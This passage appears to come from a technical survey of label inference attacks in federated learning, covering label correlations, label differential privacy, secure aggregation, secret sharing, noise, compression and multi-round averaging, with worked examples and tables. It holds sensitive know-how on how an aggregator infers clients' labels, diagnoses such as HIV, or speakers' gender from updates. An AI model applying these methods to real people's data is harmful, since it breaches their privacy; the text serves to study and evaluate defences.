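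In the earlier batch of eight patients, the attacker could work out that two had pneumonia and five had fluid on the lungs, but not whether any had both. If the two diagnoses were unrelated, the chance that both pneumonia patients also had fluid would be 36%. If the attacker knows that 80% of pneumonia patients have fluid, compared with half of other patients, the chance rises to 72%. The gradient is the same in both cases, but knowing the correlation lets the attacker infer more about individual patients.

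Correlation can also cause errors in the counts. Suppose 20 of a client's 100 scans show fluid. The model gives fluid a probability of 0.9 on those scans, 0.3 on scans that show only pneumonia and 0.05 on normal scans. If 20% of the scans without fluid show pneumonia, the average probability on the scans without fluid is 0.10, and the bias gradient is 0.06. An attacker whose public data have pneumonia in only 10% of the scans without fluid would estimate that average at 0.075. The formula with two probabilities per label then gives

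$$N = 100 \times \frac{0.075 - 0.06}{1 + 0.075 - 0.9} \approx 9$$

instead of 20. The public scans could be perfectly typical of each diagnosis and still give the wrong count, because the diagnoses occur together at a different rate.

Some training methods give the server information about these correlations. An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels by Exploring Label Correlations*, train a multi-label model across clients that each hold examples of only one label. Several clients may hold the same picture under different labels, so each client sends the server a scrambled code for every picture. The server matches the codes to learn how often labels occur together, and uses this to keep the model from confusing unrelated labels. An and colleagues designed the codes to hide which labels belong to a particular picture, but the server still learns the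 overall correlations, which the attacker in the pneumonia example needed.

### Clients with uneven labels

An and colleagues describe clients with only one label as an extreme case of label skew. Label counts reveal the label of every record for such a client, but not for a mixed batch.

But skew can make counting harder, because a client whose data is mostly one class quickly pulls the model towards that class during local training. Chen and Vikalo tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten local steps. They divided the images among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. A smaller value of its parameter $\alpha$ gives clients a more uneven mix of classes. The table gives the share of labels recovered. The last row is the approximate score for guessing equal numbers of every class, assuming each client's mix follows that distribution.

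| Attack | $\alpha$ = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wainakh and colleagues | 76.6% | 83.1% | 88.2% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Geng and colleagues | 74.7% | 81.2% | 86.7% | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| Ma and colleagues' 2023 method | 44.9% | 63.0% | 71.5% | 76.6% | 82.0% |
| RLU | 96.1% | 94.7% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 93.1% |
| Equal numbers of every class | 21% | 29% | 54% | 65% | 83% |

The three older attacks recovered fewer labels as skew increased, while RLU recovered slightly more. This fits the design of RLU, which simulates the model's growing bias toward the client's common classes. With the least skew, two of the older attacks did slightly better than RLU.

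The last row gives a baseline for the others, which is the score from guessing equal numbers of each label. At $\alpha = 5$, Ma and colleagues' 2023 method recovered 82% of labels, no better than the equal guess. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it recovered only 44.9%, but this was more than twice the equal guess's score. RLU's lead over the equal guess grew from about 10 percentage points to 75. An update from a client with very uneven labels can therefore reveal much more, even if the attack's accuracy hardly changes or falls.

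The same problem affects a conclusion by Shi and colleagues, who attacked federated distillation through clients' predictions on public data. They report that the attack works better when clients' labels are more evenly distributed. In the DS-FL system on CIFAR-10, the attack's largest error for any class was 3 percentage points when the mix of labels was nearly equal, 11 when it was uneven and 16 when it was very uneven. But randomly generated guesses had largest errors of 13, 20 and 57 points. Guessing equal shares also becomes much less accurate as skew increases. The server therefore learns more from the attack when a client's labels are uneven, even though the estimates are less exact.

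The error also did not always rise with skew. On clothing images in DS-FL, the KL divergence was 0.02 for nearly equal label mixes, 0.12 for uneven ones and 0.05 for very uneven ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the Preference Profiling Attack while varying how many clients had the same most common class. The attack remained accurate whether the clients' most common classes were similar or spread over many classes. This is a strong result when those classes differ, but when nearly all clients share one, an attacker who knows this can guess it for every client and almost always be right. The server in these tests was also not passive, so they don't show how skew affects an attack by an honest-but-curious server.

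### Noise that covers only the labels

Correlation can also undermine a client's attempt to hide its labels. Label differential privacy treats the other facts in a record as public and adds noise only to the label. It guarantees that changing one person's label changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. With two possible labels and $\varepsilon = 1$, a person could meet this guarantee by reporting the true label 73% of the time and the other label the rest of the time.

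Xue, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *LabelDP Leaks Privacy* how other facts can reveal a label even when the label is noisy. In their example, patients with a fever have either flu or HIV, and each reports a true white blood cell level and a noisy diagnosis to a data collector. The table gives the probability of each level for the two diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Low | Normal | High |
|---|---|---|---|
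| Flu | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| HIV | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A low level is 68 times as likely with HIV as with flu. If the two diagnoses were equally common, a patient with a low level would have HIV with a probability of about 99%. A noisy label of "flu" with $\varepsilon = 1$ would lower the odds from 68:1 to about 25:1, which is still a probability of about 96%. These probabilities depend on how common HIV is. If only 1% of the patients had it, a low level would raise the probability to about 41%, before accounting for the noisy label.

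Xue and colleagues measure the total leakage by multiplying the factor that the noise allows by the largest ratio that the other facts $a$ can produce between two labels $l$ and $l'$:

$$\text{leakage} = e^{\varepsilon} \times \max_{a,\,l,\,l'} \frac{P(a \mid l)}{P(a \mid l')}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the nominal factor is 2.7, but the total factor is about 185. Adding more noise to the label cannot bring the total below 68. If some white cell level never occurred with flu, the leakage would be infinite. A collector with enough patients can estimate the correlation from their true white cell levels and noisy diagnoses, so an attacker doesn't need medical literature to know it. Xue and colleagues propose adding noise to the other facts too, in an amount that depends on how strongly they correlate with the label.

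Their collector receives each patient's white cell level directly, which a federated aggregator does not. But a client that adds noise only to its labels still trains on its true inputs, and those inputs affect the gradients of the earlier layers. If an aggregator could infer from a phone's update that the phone's owner had a low white cell level, it could use the same correlation to infer the diagnosis.

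### Whether a population-wide correlation counts as leakage

Xue and colleagues count the entire factor of 68 as a loss of label privacy. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, would count none of it, because the factor holds for patients in general and would be the same whatever diagnosis a particular patient reported.

They support their position with a simple attack, in which the attacker runs a trained model on its training inputs and takes the predictions as the labels. One CIFAR-10 model, trained with very noisy labels ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) and some prior knowledge from other data, gave the right label for 86.9% of its training images and 87.6% of new images, so the attack was no more accurate on the images whose labels the model had used. This attack works on any model that makes good predictions, and Wu and colleagues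 prove that no amount of label noise can guarantee a limit on the attack's accuracy.

They argue that privacy should instead limit the attacker's advantage over the best possible guess from the inputs and the general correlations alone. Label differential privacy does limit this, to at most

$$1 - \frac{2}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

which is 5 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 46 at $\varepsilon = 1$. On a large collection of advertising records, the simple attack correctly inferred whether people had clicked in close to 97% of cases, yet at moderate values of $\varepsilon$ it did worse than the baseline. Clicks are rare, so high accuracy is easy to achieve.

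Melis and colleagues take a similar view. A useful model has to reveal something about the population, so they count leakage as a privacy violation only if the attacker learns more about the training records than about other members of the same class. They regard it as a violation when a gender model leaks whether people in the training data wear glasses, because glasses have nothing to do with the classes the model is supposed to learn.

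The opposing argument is that if an insurer correctly infers that someone has HIV, that person is harmed whether the evidence came from a model update or a medical textbook. The older literature on publishing statistics partly supports this view. Domingo-Ferrer explains that, in this literature, a disclosure occurs when an attacker who has seen the released data can determine someone's confidential attribute very precisely, even without knowing which record is theirs. Xue and colleagues likewise judge privacy by what users expect when they agree to share a noisy label, and few would expect their blood test to reveal that label.

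The attacker's total accuracy is the better measure of harm to the client, but it doesn't show whether the client could have avoided that harm by keeping its update private. To find out, a study has to compare the attacker with one who knows the same correlations and background facts but hasn't seen the update, much as Jayaraman and Evans did for ordinary models.

In the worked example, the attacker is right 55% of the time without the update and 70% of the time with it, so the update adds 15 percentage points. This is leakage even by Wu and colleagues' standard, because although the correlation is general knowledge, the attacker learned this client's task label from its update. If the task label were already public, an attacker could reach 75% from the correlation alone, and 70% accuracy would show no leakage.

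It is harder to measure what one client's update adds when the attacker learns the correlation from the federation itself. Suppose hospitals train a model that reveals a previously unknown link between a blood test and a disease. The aggregator could then use the link to infer whether a patient has the disease, even if the patient's hospital never took part. The comparison attacker should therefore have the other clients' updates and a global model trained without the target, and lack only the target's update.

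## What secure aggregation, noise and compression prevent

An aggregator cannot learn anything about a client from an update it never sees. Secure aggregation comes close to hiding each update completely by showing the aggregator only the sum of many updates. Noise and compression leave each update visible but less accurate, and partial encryption hides only some layers. A defence that works in a single round may still fail over many rounds.

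### Adding updates without seeing them

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, each hold three scans, and an untrained model gives each of three classes a probability of one third. The bias gradient for the tumour class, summed over a hospital's scans, is 1 minus the number of scans that show a tumour. Hospitals A and C have no tumour scans, and B has two.

Before sending anything, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its gradient, and the other subtracts it from its own. All sums wrap around at 100, as a clock does at 12, so 120 becomes 20 and −136 becomes 64.

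| Hospital | Tumour scans | Gradient | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | +37 +82 | 20 |
| B | 2 | −1 | −37 +55 | 17 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −82 −55 | 64 |

The three numbers add up to 101, which wraps around to 1, the true sum of the gradients. Nine scans with a probability of one third each give an expected count of 3, so the aggregator infers 3 − 1 = 2 tumour scans. It cannot tell which hospitals they belong to, because the masks make 20, 17 and 64 equally likely however the two scans are divided among the hospitals. Real clients use a separate mask for every entry of the update and a much larger range of numbers.

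Secure aggregation cannot hide the group's label counts, because the aggregator needs the sum of the clients' updates to update the global model. Wang and colleagues assumed that secure aggregation would hide the individual updates when they designed their method of counting the clients that hold a label. Sometimes the total also reveals something about each member. For example, if it shows no tumours, none of the hospitals has any. If hospitals A and C gave the aggregator their own updates, it could subtract them from the sum to obtain hospital B's.

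*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that secure aggregation makes attacks ineffective if they need a separate update from each client. These include the attack classifiers that infer one client's label mix or one speaker's gender. A practical drawback is that the masks cancel only if every client's number arrives. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) notes that the best-known masking protocol needs careful synchronisation and is sensitive to clients dropping out.

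The sum can also reveal more than label counts. In *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested whether a server could tell which of two possible updates a client had contributed to the sum. They found that secure aggregation offers weak privacy against this test even in a single round, because other clients' updates do little to hide one that has very many entries. For example, if ten clients send updates of length 1 in unrelated directions, each with a million entries, the server can multiply the sum by a candidate update entry by entry and add up the products. The result is about 1 if the candidate is in the sum and about 0 if it isn't, with a typical error of 0.003.

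This test favors the attacker, who knows both candidates exactly. An aggregator trying to infer labels doesn't have the client's records, so it can't compute the update they would produce. Ngo and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to add noise as well, but it isn't evidence that an aggregator can read one client's labels from a sum.

All of this assumes that the aggregator follows the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that an aggregator can defeat secure aggregation by altering the model it sends out.

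### Splitting updates between two servers

Clients can also hide their updates by secret sharing, which needs at least two servers. Hospital B could split its gradient of −1 into two shares, sending a random number, 68, to one server and 31 to the other. The shares add up to 99, which equals −1 when sums wrap around at 100. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all the hospitals, and adding the two totals gives the group's sum.

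*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) measured what this hides. It simulated ten oilfield sites training a shared model to recognise normal network traffic and 14 kinds of cyberattack. Each site had a different mix of traffic and took 30 training steps per round. The attacker watched the first ten rounds and ranked the classes at each site by how much the output biases had changed. The study compared this ranking with the true one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It also measured how often the site's most over-represented class was among the attacker's top three.

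| What the attacker sees | Rank correlation | Class in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | 0.81 | 70% |
| One server's shares | 0.00 | 20% |
| Both servers' shares | 0.81 | 70% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 0 | 20% |

With plain updates, even a very simple attack that uses no public data can rank a client's labels fairly well after 30 local steps. In this application, the aggregator can learn from the ranking which attacks each site suffers, which is sensitive information. The 0.00 is expected because a single share is a random number, so it confirms only that the software works. The protection depends entirely on the two servers not colluding. Wei and colleagues describe a system with any number of servers, in which an attacker has to control all of them, or intercept all the shares, to reconstruct a client's update.

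Hiding updates also makes it harder to notice sabotage. When two of the ten sites sent reversed and enlarged updates, ordinary FedAvg's score for recognising the 15 classes fell from 0.71 to 0.09 out of 1. PVBRF-ID kept the score at 0.70 by having its two servers jointly check each hidden update's size and direction, learning only whether it passes.

The pass or fail result of the size check can leak information too. With a strict size limit, the servers rejected 44% of honest updates, mostly from sites with unusual traffic, so a rejection suggested that the site's traffic was unusual. With a looser limit, they rejected under 1%, and the results revealed almost nothing.

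The system sent about 19 times as much data as ordinary FedAvg. That figure is partly an estimate, because Aljumaily and colleagues simulated some of the cryptographic steps instead of implementing them.

### What differential privacy guarantees

To define differential privacy precisely, let $M$ be the random procedure that turns a client's data into the update it sends. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring data sets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible updates,

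$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that both data sets produce any given update with almost the same probability. $\delta$ allows a small chance that this limit fails.

If $D$ and $D'$ differ in a fact with two equally likely values, and $\delta$ is zero, no attacker can infer that fact with accuracy above $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$. This limit is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$, 99.3% for $\varepsilon = 5$ and more than 99.99% for $\varepsilon = 10$, so the guarantee at $\varepsilon = 10$ barely limits the attacker's accuracy.

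The protection differential privacy gives depends on which data sets count as neighbours. Under record-level privacy, neighbours differ in one record, so the guarantee can hide whether a particular patient has a tumour, but not that a fifth of a hospital's patients do. Under client-level privacy, neighbours differ in all of one client's data, so the guarantee also covers the client's label mix and its user's gender. Record-level privacy protects groups of records more weakly than single records. If a speaker has 23 recordings, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for each recording becomes $\varepsilon = 23$ for all of them together. Only this weaker guarantee covers the speaker's gender, because gender affects every recording.

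To obtain such a guarantee, a client first clips its update $g$ to a maximum length $C$ and then adds random noise to every entry:

$$\tilde g = \frac{g}{\max(1, \lVert g \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Clipping limits how far the data can move the update, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. For record-level privacy, the client can clip each record's gradient separately before averaging. Clipping a whole update gives little protection by itself because it shrinks every entry by the same factor, which preserves the entries' signs and proportions.

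Noise protects a client from the aggregator only if the client adds it before sending its update. If the aggregator adds the noise after combining the updates, the finished model is protected, but the aggregator has already seen every update without noise.

Secure aggregation can reduce the noise each client needs to add. If 100 clients each add a tenth of the noise that a single client would need, their sum contains the full amount, because the sum of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients. But if secure aggregation fails, each update is poorly protected. In Wei and colleagues' system, every client adds the full amount, so the guarantee still holds if all the servers collude.

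### Why weak guarantees stopped the gender attack

Feng and colleagues tested noise against their gender attack under FedSGD, using $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000, with $\delta = 0.1$ and a clipping limit of 1.5. With one update per client, the attack became much less accurate even at $\varepsilon = 1000$, and it failed at $\varepsilon = 10$ and below. Emotion recognition got worse by only 1 to 2% on two of the speech collections and 4 to 5% on CREMA-D when $\varepsilon$ was 100 or 1,000, but it got substantially worse when $\varepsilon$ was 10 or less.

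The 2022 study reports exact figures for FedAvg with $\delta = 0.5$. The table shows averages over three speech datasets and two ways of representing speech. Random guessing would score 50% for gender and 25% for emotion.

| $\varepsilon$ | Gender inferred correctly | Emotion recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 86% | 59.3% |
| 50 | 61% | 58.5% |
| 25 | 54% | 57.6% |
| 10 | 51% | 57.1% |
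| 5 | 50% | 53.8% |

At $\varepsilon = 25$, the attack did little better than guessing, and the noise reduced emotion accuracy by less than two percentage points. But the formal guarantee at this level is practically meaningless, because it allows a probability to change by a factor of $e^{25}$, or 72 billion, and with $\delta = 0.5$ even that limit can fail half the time. Although Feng and colleagues call the method user-level, their definition compares data sets that differ in one sample, so the guarantee for a speaker's gender is weaker still. Aljumaily and colleagues added noise with $\varepsilon$ between 17 and 113 and declined to call it differential privacy, because values that large guarantee little.

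The attack failed because the noise was large compared with the update, even though the privacy guarantee was weak. Clipping limits the update to a length of at most $C$. By the formula in the 2022 study, a client with 23 recordings and $\varepsilon = 50$ then adds noise with a standard deviation of about $0.009C$ to each entry. The first layer can have about 253,000 weights, and the noise over all of them has a length of about $4.6C$, so the attack classifier receives mostly noise. The noise affects the emotion model much less, because averaging seven to ten clients per round over 200 rounds cancels most of it.

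The noise might not stop a better attacker. The guarantee has to hold against an attacker who knows exactly where in the update to look, and the noise in any one direction is still only $0.009C$. If men's and women's updates differed by $0.05C$ along a direction the attacker knew, the difference would be more than five times the noise. The attacker would still make mistakes because speakers of the same gender differ from each other, but the noise would cause very few.

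The attacker in the 2022 study was also poorly prepared for noise, because Feng and colleagues reused a classifier they had trained on updates without it. An aggregator that knows the protocol could add the same noise to its simulated updates and train the classifier to recognize the patterns that remain. Ma and colleagues train their attack this way, using virtual clients with different amounts of noise, and report that it remains effective under differential privacy.

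*IntraShuffler* trains a denoiser, a model that estimates the original gradient from a noisy one. The server can make its own training examples because it knows how clients add noise. In tests mainly on household electricity use, denoising raised the gradients' cosine similarity to the true ones from 0.12 to 0.45. The server then inferred coarse facts, such as whether a household was active mostly by day or by night. It was right 41% of the time for clients with $\varepsilon$ up to 1, 63% for those between 1 and 4, and 81% for those above 4. The paper treats accuracy of about a third as near random.

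These $\varepsilon$ values apply to a single round, while those in Feng and colleagues' 2022 study cover all 200 rounds, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But *IntraShuffler* shows that a passive server can recover useful information from updates that look like noise. No denoiser can break the differential privacy guarantee, because processing a private update without further access to the data cannot weaken its privacy. The guarantee from a small client-level $\varepsilon$ therefore also covers future attacks, whereas the results at $\varepsilon$ = 25 or 1,000 apply only to the attack that Feng and colleagues tested.

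The noise in the 2022 study has to hide a change in one of 23 recordings. Client-level privacy would require hiding a change in all of them, so the noise would have to be about 23 times as large.

### Noise and compression against label counting

An attacker counting task labels already knows to look in the output layer. Wainakh and colleagues tested several defences against the version of their attack that uses public data. They measured the attack's results over one round on an untrained digit classifier, and measured accuracy on models trained to convergence with the same defence.

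| Defence | Attack | Model accuracy, FedSGD | Model accuracy, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Effective | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Better than guessing | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 1$ | Better than guessing | At most 10.1% | At most 13.5% |
| Clipping to length 1, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Ineffective for larger batches | At most 52.4% | 52.5% |
| Dropping 80% of entries | Ineffective, except for very small FedSGD batches | 91.9% | 89.3% |

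Without clipping, the attack still worked with enough noise to ruin the model, probably because it adds up all the weight gradients for a class, which cancels much of the noise. Clipping the update to length 1 made the same noise much larger relative to the update. This stopped the attack on larger batches but also lowered the model's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

Wainakh and colleagues instead recommend compression, which also reduces the amount of data to send. The client sends only the largest entries of its gradient and accumulates the others over later rounds until they are large enough to send. Dropping 20% of the entries had little effect on the attack, but under FedAvg, dropping 40% was enough to protect batches of eight or more. Dropping 80% lowered model accuracy by 1.4 percentage points under FedSGD and 5.2 under FedAvg.

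In the earlier batch with three records of class 1 and one of class 2, compression hides the rarer label better than the common one. The bias gradients are −0.417, +0.083 and +0.333. If the client sends only the one largest in magnitude, the aggregator receives −0.417, 0 and 0. The counting formula then gives three records of class 1 and 1.33 of each other class. Because the aggregator knows that there are only four records, it can infer that three belong to class 1, but not which class the fourth belongs to.

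Compression gives little protection to a batch of one record. With ten classes and an untrained model, the true class has a gradient of −0.9 and the others +0.1, so the entry that reveals the label is the largest in magnitude and the most likely to be kept. This may be why dropping 80% of the entries worked under FedSGD only for batches of four or more.

Compression also doesn't guarantee that labels stay private, and Wainakh and colleagues did not adapt their attack to it. An aggregator could compress its own simulated updates in the same way and train a classifier on the results. The entries left after compression may still contain information about the labels, even though one attack did worse than random guessing.

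### Encrypting part of an update

With homomorphic encryption, the aggregator can sum clients' updates without decrypting them. Encrypting every entry takes a lot of computation, so some systems encrypt only the output layer's updates, where labels are easiest to infer. The aggregator still receives the other layers' updates unencrypted.

The attack in *GDBR* recovers labels from those other layers. On random batches of 64 images, it scored from 81% on handwritten digits to 95% on ImageNet, using the strict measure that also penalises wrongly inferred labels. It didn't need realistic public data, as it still scored between 80% and 92% with random noise as input instead of images.

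The attack works mainly in the first round, because the server needs the output layer's weights and can no longer see them once clients start to encrypt their updates. The server in these tests also had unusual control over the model. It chose the starting weights of the final layers and, in some networks, replaced a standard pooling layer with a convolution that suited the attack. A server that designs the model could do both without departing from the protocol later, but the published scores may overstate what a server could recover if it had to run a standard network chosen by somebody else.

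Encrypting only the output layer would do almost nothing to hide a speaker's gender in Feng and colleagues' emotion model, because an attack using only the first layer's update was nearly as accurate as one using the whole update. The client has to know which sensitive label to protect before choosing which layers to encrypt. Encrypting the whole update avoids this choice and, like secure aggregation, leaves the aggregator with only the sum of the clients' updates.

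### Adding noise to the labels

A client can also randomly change some of its labels before training, so that the gradient reveals the changed labels instead of the true ones. Few studies have tried this in federated learning, and Wei and colleagues' table of more than 70 studies on differential privacy includes almost none that add noise only to labels.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 200 of which show tumours, and it applies label differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$, so that each label has a 27% chance of being reversed. About 361 scans will then carry the label "tumour". An aggregator that counts them and knows the probability of a reversal can correct for it:

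$$\frac{0.361 - 0.269}{0.731 - 0.269} \approx 0.20$$

The random reversals make this estimate uncertain by about three percentage points, but the aggregator still learns that probably between 17% and 23% of the scans show tumours. The noise does protect individual patients unless other facts reveal their diagnosis, because a scan labelled "tumour" now has only a 40% chance of showing one.

Label noise is therefore better suited to a phone that holds a single label than to a hospital that wants to hide its label distribution. But the model then has to learn from data in which more than a quarter of the labels are wrong.

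## How the number of rounds a client joins changes the result

A client such as a hospital may send hundreds of updates, and the aggregator can keep them all. Each update adds evidence about the client, but individual updates tend to reveal less as the shared model improves. Which effect is larger depends on what the attacker wants to know and how the client protects its updates.

### What repeated guesses add

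Suppose an attack classifier guesses a client's gender from one update and is right 60% of the time. If its mistakes in different rounds were independent, the attacker could take a majority vote. A vote over five rounds succeeds if at least three guesses are right:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.6^i\, 0.4^{5-i} \approx 0.68$$

With 25 rounds, the vote would be right 85% of the time.

Real rounds add less than independent guesses would because the client trains on the same records each time. If a man's voice changes the model the way women's voices usually do, the classifier will probably misclassify him in most rounds. Suppose it is right in 70% of rounds for three-quarters of clients, but in only 30% of rounds for the rest. A single guess is still right 60% of the time on average, but voting across rounds now helps much less.

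| Rounds in the vote | Independent mistakes | One client in four usually misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% |

To tell which column is closer to the truth, an attacker would need to know how often the classifier repeats the same mistake about the same client. The success rate for single updates doesn't measure this.

Further rounds give the attacker new evidence when the client uses a different batch each time. If a tenth of a hospital's scans show tumours, an attacker who perfectly counts the labels in one random batch of 32 will still typically misestimate that share by 5.3 percentage points. Averaging over 20 such batches reduces the typical error to 1.2 points.

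### What later rounds reveal

A record's gradient in the output layer is the model's prediction minus the label, so it shrinks as predictions improve. In an untrained model with ten classes, the true class has a gradient of −0.9. Once the model gives that class a probability of 0.95, the gradient is −0.05. An error of 0.02 in the attacker's estimate of the probability is about 2% of the first gradient's size but 40% of the second's.

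Wainakh and colleagues measured this decline by dividing MNIST among 750 clients with 80 images each. In each round, 100 randomly chosen clients trained with batches of eight, and the attacker targeted one of them. Under FedSGD, LLG became clearly less accurate as the model improved. But when the model was close to 93% accurate, the simplest version of the attack and the version with public data both still recovered more than 60% of labels, compared with about 32% for random guessing.

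The decline was less steady under FedAvg. The success rate of the two LLG versions that experiment on the model rose between iterations 100 and 300, then fell from 80% to about 70% with dummy images and 60% with public data. Random guessing scored about 40%. DLG, the slower attack that searches for matching inputs and labels, stayed near 80% and did better than LLG for most of the training. The small batches suited DLG, so DLG may not do as well on larger ones.

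RLU also becomes less accurate as the model trains, even though it estimates the model's current predictions. The next table shows the share of labels recovered after ten local steps on an untrained model and on one with 90% training accuracy.

| Data set | RLU, untrained | RLU, trained | Ma and colleagues' 2023 method, trained | Geng and colleagues, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 100% | 75.6% | 59.3% | 42.3% |
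| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.1% | 72.6% | 48.7% | 42.5% |

Chen and Vikalo attribute the figures in the third column to Ma and colleagues' method, but the figures must be RLU's, because adding RLU's stated lead of 17.3 points to 83.3% would give more than 100%. The last two columns are RLU's figures minus the stated leads.

If these clients' labels were as uneven as those in the main tests on untrained models, guessing equal numbers of every class would recover about 54% of the labels on CIFAR-10. The two older attacks therefore reveal little about the labels when the CIFAR-10 model is well trained, while RLU still reveals a good deal.

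Estimates of a client's label distribution can deteriorate too, as Ramakrishna and Dán's did on MNIST.

There is less evidence on how training affects the leakage of sensitive labels. Feng and colleagues combine early and late rounds in the success rates they report for their gender attack.

### Ways to combine rounds

If early updates reveal more about the labels than later ones, giving every round an equal vote can make the attack less accurate. Suppose a guess from round 1 is right 90% of the time and guesses from two later rounds are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote over the three is right only 79% of the time, so the attacker would do better to ignore the later rounds.

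For independent guesses between two equally likely labels, the best weight for a guess with accuracy $p_r$ is

$$w_r = \log \frac{p_r}{1-p_r}$$

The first guess gets a weight of 2.2 and each later guess gets 0.4, so the first decides the result unless enough later guesses agree on a different answer. An attacker could estimate $p_r$ for each stage of training by simulating clients.

Shi and colleagues average a client's predictions on public data over ten rounds, and the gender attack can average several updates before classifying the result. Averaging updates works best when the useful part of each update stays the same and the rest varies at random.

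Zhou and colleagues' Preference Profiling Attack accepts an answer only after its classifier has given it in several consecutive rounds. Suppose there are two possible answers, each guess is right 60% of the time, and the attacker waits for three identical guesses in a row. If the mistakes are independent, the attacker accepts an answer after about 6.6 rounds on average, and that answer is right 73% of the time, compared with 71% for a majority vote over seven rounds. The rule can't correct a mistake that the classifier makes about the same client every time.

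Classifiers that take a client's whole history as input, such as those in the virtual-client attack and Fed-Listing, can learn how much weight to give each round. They can also use how the client's updates change during training, which a vote across rounds leaves out.

Fed-Listing uses updates from 50 rounds, so it works most easily if the client takes part in every round, as a hospital might. A phone that the server selects for a tenth of the rounds would provide only about five of those updates. The attacker would then have to simulate clients with similar gaps, or use a classifier that accepts records of different lengths.

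### Averaging away the noise

Training on the same records limits what a vote can gain, but it helps an attacker remove noise. If a client adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every update, the noise in the average of $R$ updates has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

Any part of the update that stays the same, such as a consistent effect of the speaker's gender, keeps its full size.

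In their 2022 study of FedAvg, Feng and colleagues gave the attacker one, five, ten or all of a client's updates. Training took 200 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each, so a client sent about 20 updates on average. The table shows the length of the noise in the first layer as a multiple of the clipping limit, calculated from the study's noise formula for a client with 23 recordings and the larger of the two input sizes.

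| $\varepsilon$ | Noise in one update | Noise in the average of 20 | Gender inferred from one update | Effect of using more updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 61% | Large improvement |
| 25 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 54% | Large improvement |
| 10 | 23 | 5.1 | 51% | Little change |
| 5 | 46 | 10 | 50% | Little change |

For example, Feng and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.3% at $\varepsilon = 50$ when the attacker has all the updates, which is within the 78% to 93% range that the attack reached from a single update without noise. The table may also explain why $\varepsilon = 10$ still protected the labels. The average of 20 updates at that level contains slightly more noise than one update at $\varepsilon = 50$, and the noise in that one update was already enough to make the attack unreliable.

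In later tests under FedSGD, Feng and colleagues found the same pattern at higher values of $\varepsilon$. With several updates, the gender attack worked again at $\varepsilon = 1000$, but it still failed when the privacy guarantee was strong.

The recovery at $\varepsilon = 50$ does not mean that differential privacy broke down. The 2022 study chose its noise to cover all 200 rounds, so it had already allowed for an attacker with every update. If $q$ is the share of clients in each round and $T$ the number of rounds, a client sends about $qT$ updates, and the noise formula contains $\sqrt{qT}$. Averaging all the updates divides the noise by the same $\sqrt{qT}$, which leaves

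$$\frac{2C}{n_k} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

in each entry, however long training lasts. Here $C$ is the clipping limit and $n_k$ the client's number of recordings. An attacker with one update faces about 4.5 times as much noise as this, so the single-update tests made a weak guarantee look stronger than it was.

If a system instead sets its noise for a single round, the guarantee weakens with each round the client joins. Under the simplest rule, the privacy parameters add up, so $k$ updates that each satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy together satisfy $(k\varepsilon, k\delta)$-differential privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0$, an attacker who sees one update can guess which of two equally likely values is correct with at most about 51% accuracy. After 20 updates, the total $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the limit is about 73%.

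A more precise calculation for Gaussian noise gives a smaller total. Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, use a formula that works out to

$$\varepsilon = \frac{R}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2R\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

after $R$ rounds, with $\sigma$ measured as a multiple of the clipping limit. For $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon$ is 5.3 after one round, 31 after 20 and 98 after 100. Simply adding up the 20 rounds would give 106.

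Some of the paper's totals don't follow from this formula. The paper lists $\varepsilon = 12.1$ for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 31.4 for $\sigma = 1$, but more noise cannot give a weaker privacy guarantee. The formula gives 83 for $\sigma = 0.5$. For the noise levels the paper recommends, 0.1 and 0.2, the formula gives about 1,215 and 357, while the paper lists 296 and 74. Even the paper's lower figures would guarantee almost no privacy.

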